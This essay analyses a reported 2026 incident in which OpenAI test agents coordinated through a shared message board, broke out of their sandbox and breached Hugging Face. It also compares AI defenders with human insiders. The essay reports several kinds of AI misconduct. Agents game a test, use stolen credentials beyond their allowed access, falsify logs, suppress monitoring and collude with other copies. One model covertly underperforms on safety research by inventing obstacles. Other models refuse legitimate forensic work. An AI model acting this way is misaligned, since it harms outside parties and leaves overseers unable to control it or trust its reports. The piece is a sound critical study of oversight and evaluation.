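| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file. Others began leaving notes too | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents used the service to reach the internet. Others used strangers' exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face | Around this time, an internal team saw the notes and some of the forbidden internet use |
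| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service | No response reported |
| 27 June | Agents probed the internal network | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and the message board, but advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents crashed the service | Staff found that agents had taken it over, shut it down and cancelled the agents' credentials |
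| 7 July | Agents started new test runs | OpenAI restarted the tests, using a rebuilt service with tighter limits |
| 8–10 July | Agents reached the internet again, set up a new message board and found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | No response reported |
| 19 July | Agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | An alert led staff to investigate and stop the tests |
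| 20–21 July | None reported | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private collections of code, along with some private data. They could have done more damage, but Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, told Forlini that they ran every destructive command to the company's cloud services only as a simulation.

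OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in, and more than six weeks from the first sighting of the notes. The staff who handled the June alert knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. Similarly, the warnings about Bruce Ivins never reached anyone who could suspend his access.

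In early July, staff responded as they might to any insecure software. They reported the flaw to the company that makes the service, blocked the routes the agents had used, and erased the messages by rebuilding the service. But the research model had trained during the weeks when the first board was in use, and its agents found another way to leave notes on the rebuilt service, even though the old messages were gone.

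OpenAI's monitoring did nothing to limit the harm to Hugging Face, which had cut the agents off by 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a concerned customer, unaware that its own models were responsible. In *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called analysing agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" and said he didn't know why leading developers weren't doing it. The failure resembles that of the police forces that recorded every licence-plate search but didn't read the records.

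### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the attack to three conditions that happened to coincide: impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these probably have no legitimate solution. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that can't succeed honestly, and has been trained to hardly ever give up, keeps looking for other ways to get a passing score. This is called reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as its designers intended. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

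Training had encouraged the habit. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the training system rewarded it. OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that probing of forbidden infrastructure had increased as the run went on. This resembles drift in people, except that the developer's own training process caused it.

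OpenAI's main defence is that customers never use its models under these conditions. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests and left out the instructions and automatic reviews that its products use. In later experiments, the normal product set-up cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each session OpenAI tested.

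A 100-fold reduction is large, though OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary and measured them after it knew what to look for. The reduction is also less reassuring when many agents are involved. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so the same reduction would have left about seven, and a single agent found both the first working credentials and the first weakness in Hugging Face's systems.

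OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but staff got an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so its new rules for responding to alerts seem more important than the better detector. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

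### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their results.

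OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the main message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

No background check would look for their motive. Within hours (less than four, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary with the same title), agents on the board had worked out how to produce the answer that ExploitGym required for any task. They could have submitted those answers and passed. But they had read the research paper that introduced the test, and inferred from it that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any agent that had cheated. Although OpenAI used no such grader, most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool one.

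METR also found that agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This counts against an early impression, which Forlini reported in July, that the models may not have thought they were cheating. A few agents held back. One declined to join because the activity looked malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative.

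The agents lacked greed but still had loyalties. Many worked for what they called the "collective", even at the expense of their own tasks. Some recruited agents that had little working time left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably make them fail. "We should obey collective," one recruited agent wrote before agreeing. Friends and relatives often recruited human spies, and messages from other copies appear to have had a similar effect on these agents.

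None of the agents alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some of those reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. If each of the 1,200 agents on the board had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be about one in 170,000. So either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or the agents shared a disposition not to report, or both. By comparison, somebody reported a concern in 23 of PERSEREC's 83 cases.

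The investigation also weakens the argument from complete logs. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, because they expected the imagined grader to read it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries to show actions or results that differed from what had happened. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments revealed by the agents' written reasoning, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received.

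The inquiry has serious limits. METR and OpenAI agreed on its scope, which excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's response, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential details. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

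Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but was not confident that its investigators would have noticed.

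### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea that AI systems ran amok. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks, which OpenAI's own timeline supports. No court has ruled on these claims.

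*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If so, the agents' interference with oversight went beyond a test with an imaginary grader.

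The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's description of the attack as one of "80 known incidents". YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI told it of more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly reported only 27. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted and how many sessions it ran. OpenAI's own review covered millions of sessions, so the rate could be very low. The count also rises when a company looks harder for incidents, as it does with complaints against doctors.

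OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. That reply may help the company in court, but it also suggests that anyone choosing an AI defender won't avoid the problem by changing supplier.

Courts sent Martino and Peter Williams to prison, which may deter others in their positions. Punishing a model would not deter the next one. As the lawsuit also shows, penalties can only work by giving the model's developer a reason to be more careful.

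### What testing can establish

In principle, a developer can test a model in realistic situations, count how often it misbehaves, and deploy it only if the rate is low enough. Four results from late 2026 suggest that such testing is worth doing but proves less than the figure of 300,000 clean sessions implies.

In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose.

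| Model | Described as research on AI capabilities | Described as safety research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | About 16% of graded items completed | About 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Essentially no gap between the two | Essentially no gap between the two |

The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. Some of those doubts were reasonable, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The concealment makes this a problem for defenders. A security team can take a refused task to somebody else, but if it gets a half-hearted search for flaws presented as a thorough one, it may conclude that its network is safe.

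OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company has not found the exact cause. The older model showed no gap, so a clean result for one version is weak evidence about the next. An evaluator would also have to test the same skill under several stated purposes, including some the model might object to, because a single test of whether it can find flaws would not show whether it tries equally hard for every client.

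Anthropic's results are more encouraging. It put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside. Mythos 5, the model Anthropic gave to its trusted partners in June, did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Anthropic cut the rate by more than nine-tenths within months, which no police academy could do with its recruits.

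Still, 3.1% is about one scenario in 32. If each opportunity were independent, a model with that rate would have about a 50% chance of taking at least one of the first 22. The scenarios were designed to elicit this behavior, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower, but an agent that defends networks all day will often come across other people's credentials.

The improvement may also be smaller than it appears. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of being in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

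Suppose a model completes 1,000 test sessions without misbehaving. By the rule of three, its failure rate should be below 0.3%. But if it suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 clean sessions are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.5%.

A less pessimistic reading is also possible. A model can consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is one, and it might behave just as well either way. If it also suspects a test during real work, it might stay on its best behaviour there too. But suspicion doesn't guarantee good conduct. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being evaluated, and this made them behave worse because they cared about the score. An evaluator therefore needs to know both whether a model has noticed the test and what it thinks the test rewards.

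The fourth result compares developers. In early December, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

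The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so a buyer's choice of model matters a great deal. The developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model will cheat, since two of Google's models cheated at very different rates.

A buyer could reasonably use the tracker to rule out the models at the bottom, but it is weaker evidence for trusting those at the top. Cheating on a task is different from attacking a stranger's network, 25 scenarios can't cover everything a defender does, and developers can train their models to do well on a public test. GPT-6.2 Astra's low score also doesn't show whether it tries equally hard at all kinds of work, which was the problem with GPT-6 Astra.

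### When every guard is a copy

A developer can run 1,000 copies of a model at once to defend a hospital, a bank and a power company. If the model is good, all three get a good defender, but any fault in the model is present in every copy. These shared faults are the main difference between a workforce of AI systems and a workforce of people.

Suppose that N guards have to approve a dangerous action, and each wrongly approves it with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

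p^N

If three guards each have a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If the guards are identical copies that see the same information, whatever fools one will probably fool the rest, so the chance that all three fail may be close to 1%, in which case the second and third guards add almost no protection.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a share c of each guard's failures comes from a flaw common to all of them, and the rest are independent. The chance that all fail is then roughly

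cp + ((1 − c)p)^N

| Number of guards | Independent failures | One failure in ten shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 1% |

If three guards each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, all three are about 1,000 times as likely to fail together as independent guards would be. Adding a fourth hardly helps, because the shared flaw would still make all of them fail together at least 0.1% of the time. Reducing what the guards have in common then helps much more than adding guards.

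Copies of a model don't always act alike, because they receive different tasks and information, and chance affects what each one writes. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched in July never joined the message board. But those that did acted more alike, because they shared a disposition and the board exposed them to the same trigger. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them took part.

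As with people who offend in groups, shared faults don't necessarily raise the average number of failures. Suppose each of 1,000 defenders has a 0.1% chance of turning harmful in a year. The average is one offender a year, whether the defenders are people or copies of one AI system. If they are people who act independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one offends, and the others are still there to stop the damage. If they are perfect copies facing the same trigger, there is a 99.9% chance that none offends and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 offend at once.

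If the harm can be repaired, an operator might well prefer the copies, because it would have many years without an incident. If the harm can't be repaired, the choice depends on how much a single offender can do. When one person with a dangerous tool could cause a catastrophe alone, having defenders who fail independently gives little protection. When a catastrophe would require many defenders to fail together, as when every hospital's guard lets the same attacker in, copies are much more dangerous.

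The obvious remedy is to use different kinds of defenders. An operator could have a different developer's model check the first model's work, and ask a person to approve anything irreversible. The second model would not be fully independent, since developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, and OpenAI's remark about every major developer implies that they all share some faults. A tired person who approves whatever the model recommends isn't independent either. But a person and a model probably share fewer faults than two copies of the same model do, and even a modest reduction in c lowers the floor.

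### People and AI systems compared

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money, grievance, loyalty to friends, occasionally blackmail | Getting a good score, helping other copies, ethical doubts; no known case of greed |
| Prediction | Past conduct helps, but most offenders have no clear warning signs | Repeated tests are possible, but the model may recognise them, and results may not hold for the next version |
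| Detection | Employers see little, and offenders can hide for years | Operators can record nearly everything, but someone has to read it, and agents may falsify parts |
| Revocation | One person loses access but keeps what they know | The operator can stop every copy at once, but loses all those defenders too |

AI systems have an advantage over people in that they lack the motive behind the betrayal of DigitalMint's clients, but this advantage is limited because an outsider may be able to supply a motive. The agents in July treated messages from strangers on an unsecured board as assignments. Late in the attack, some began signing their messages because they had noticed how easy it was to impersonate one another. An attacker who could post to such a board could give the agents assignments without bribing anyone.

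Harmful behavior is considerably easier to detect in AI systems than in people, but this advantage is mostly unused. The investigators could reconstruct in six days what 1,200 agents had done and why, which would be impossible with 1,200 people. OpenAI had the same records throughout, and could have dealt with the problem before any outsider was hurt if it had read them in May.

Revoking an AI system's access can take more than switching it off. OpenAI did not stop all use of the research model until 25 July, six days after the alert, and it also had to stop the models derived from it. Access material that the agents had stored on the shared service outlasted their sessions. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found it and used it to regain administrator control. A dismissed employee's password creates the same risk if nobody cancels it. In both cases, the operator has to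 search for any remaining means of access as well as stop whoever left it.

The larger drawback of revocation is that it removes good defenders along with bad ones. A police force can dismiss a corrupt officer and keep the rest, but an operator that discovers a serious fault in its only model has to choose between running a faulty defender everywhere and having none. The operator is then under pressure to keep a suspect model running, particularly during an attack. If it already has a second model in place, and people who can do the most urgent work by hand, it can switch the first one off without being left undefended.

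AI defenders can also fail by doing too little. Forlini reports that when Hugging Face tried to investigate the July attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, the models refused much of the work because of their safety restrictions, and the team turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A human investigator would have understood that the malicious code was evidence. The people at Hugging Face could recognise a mistaken refusal and switch models, but an automated defence built on one model would have stopped when that model refused.
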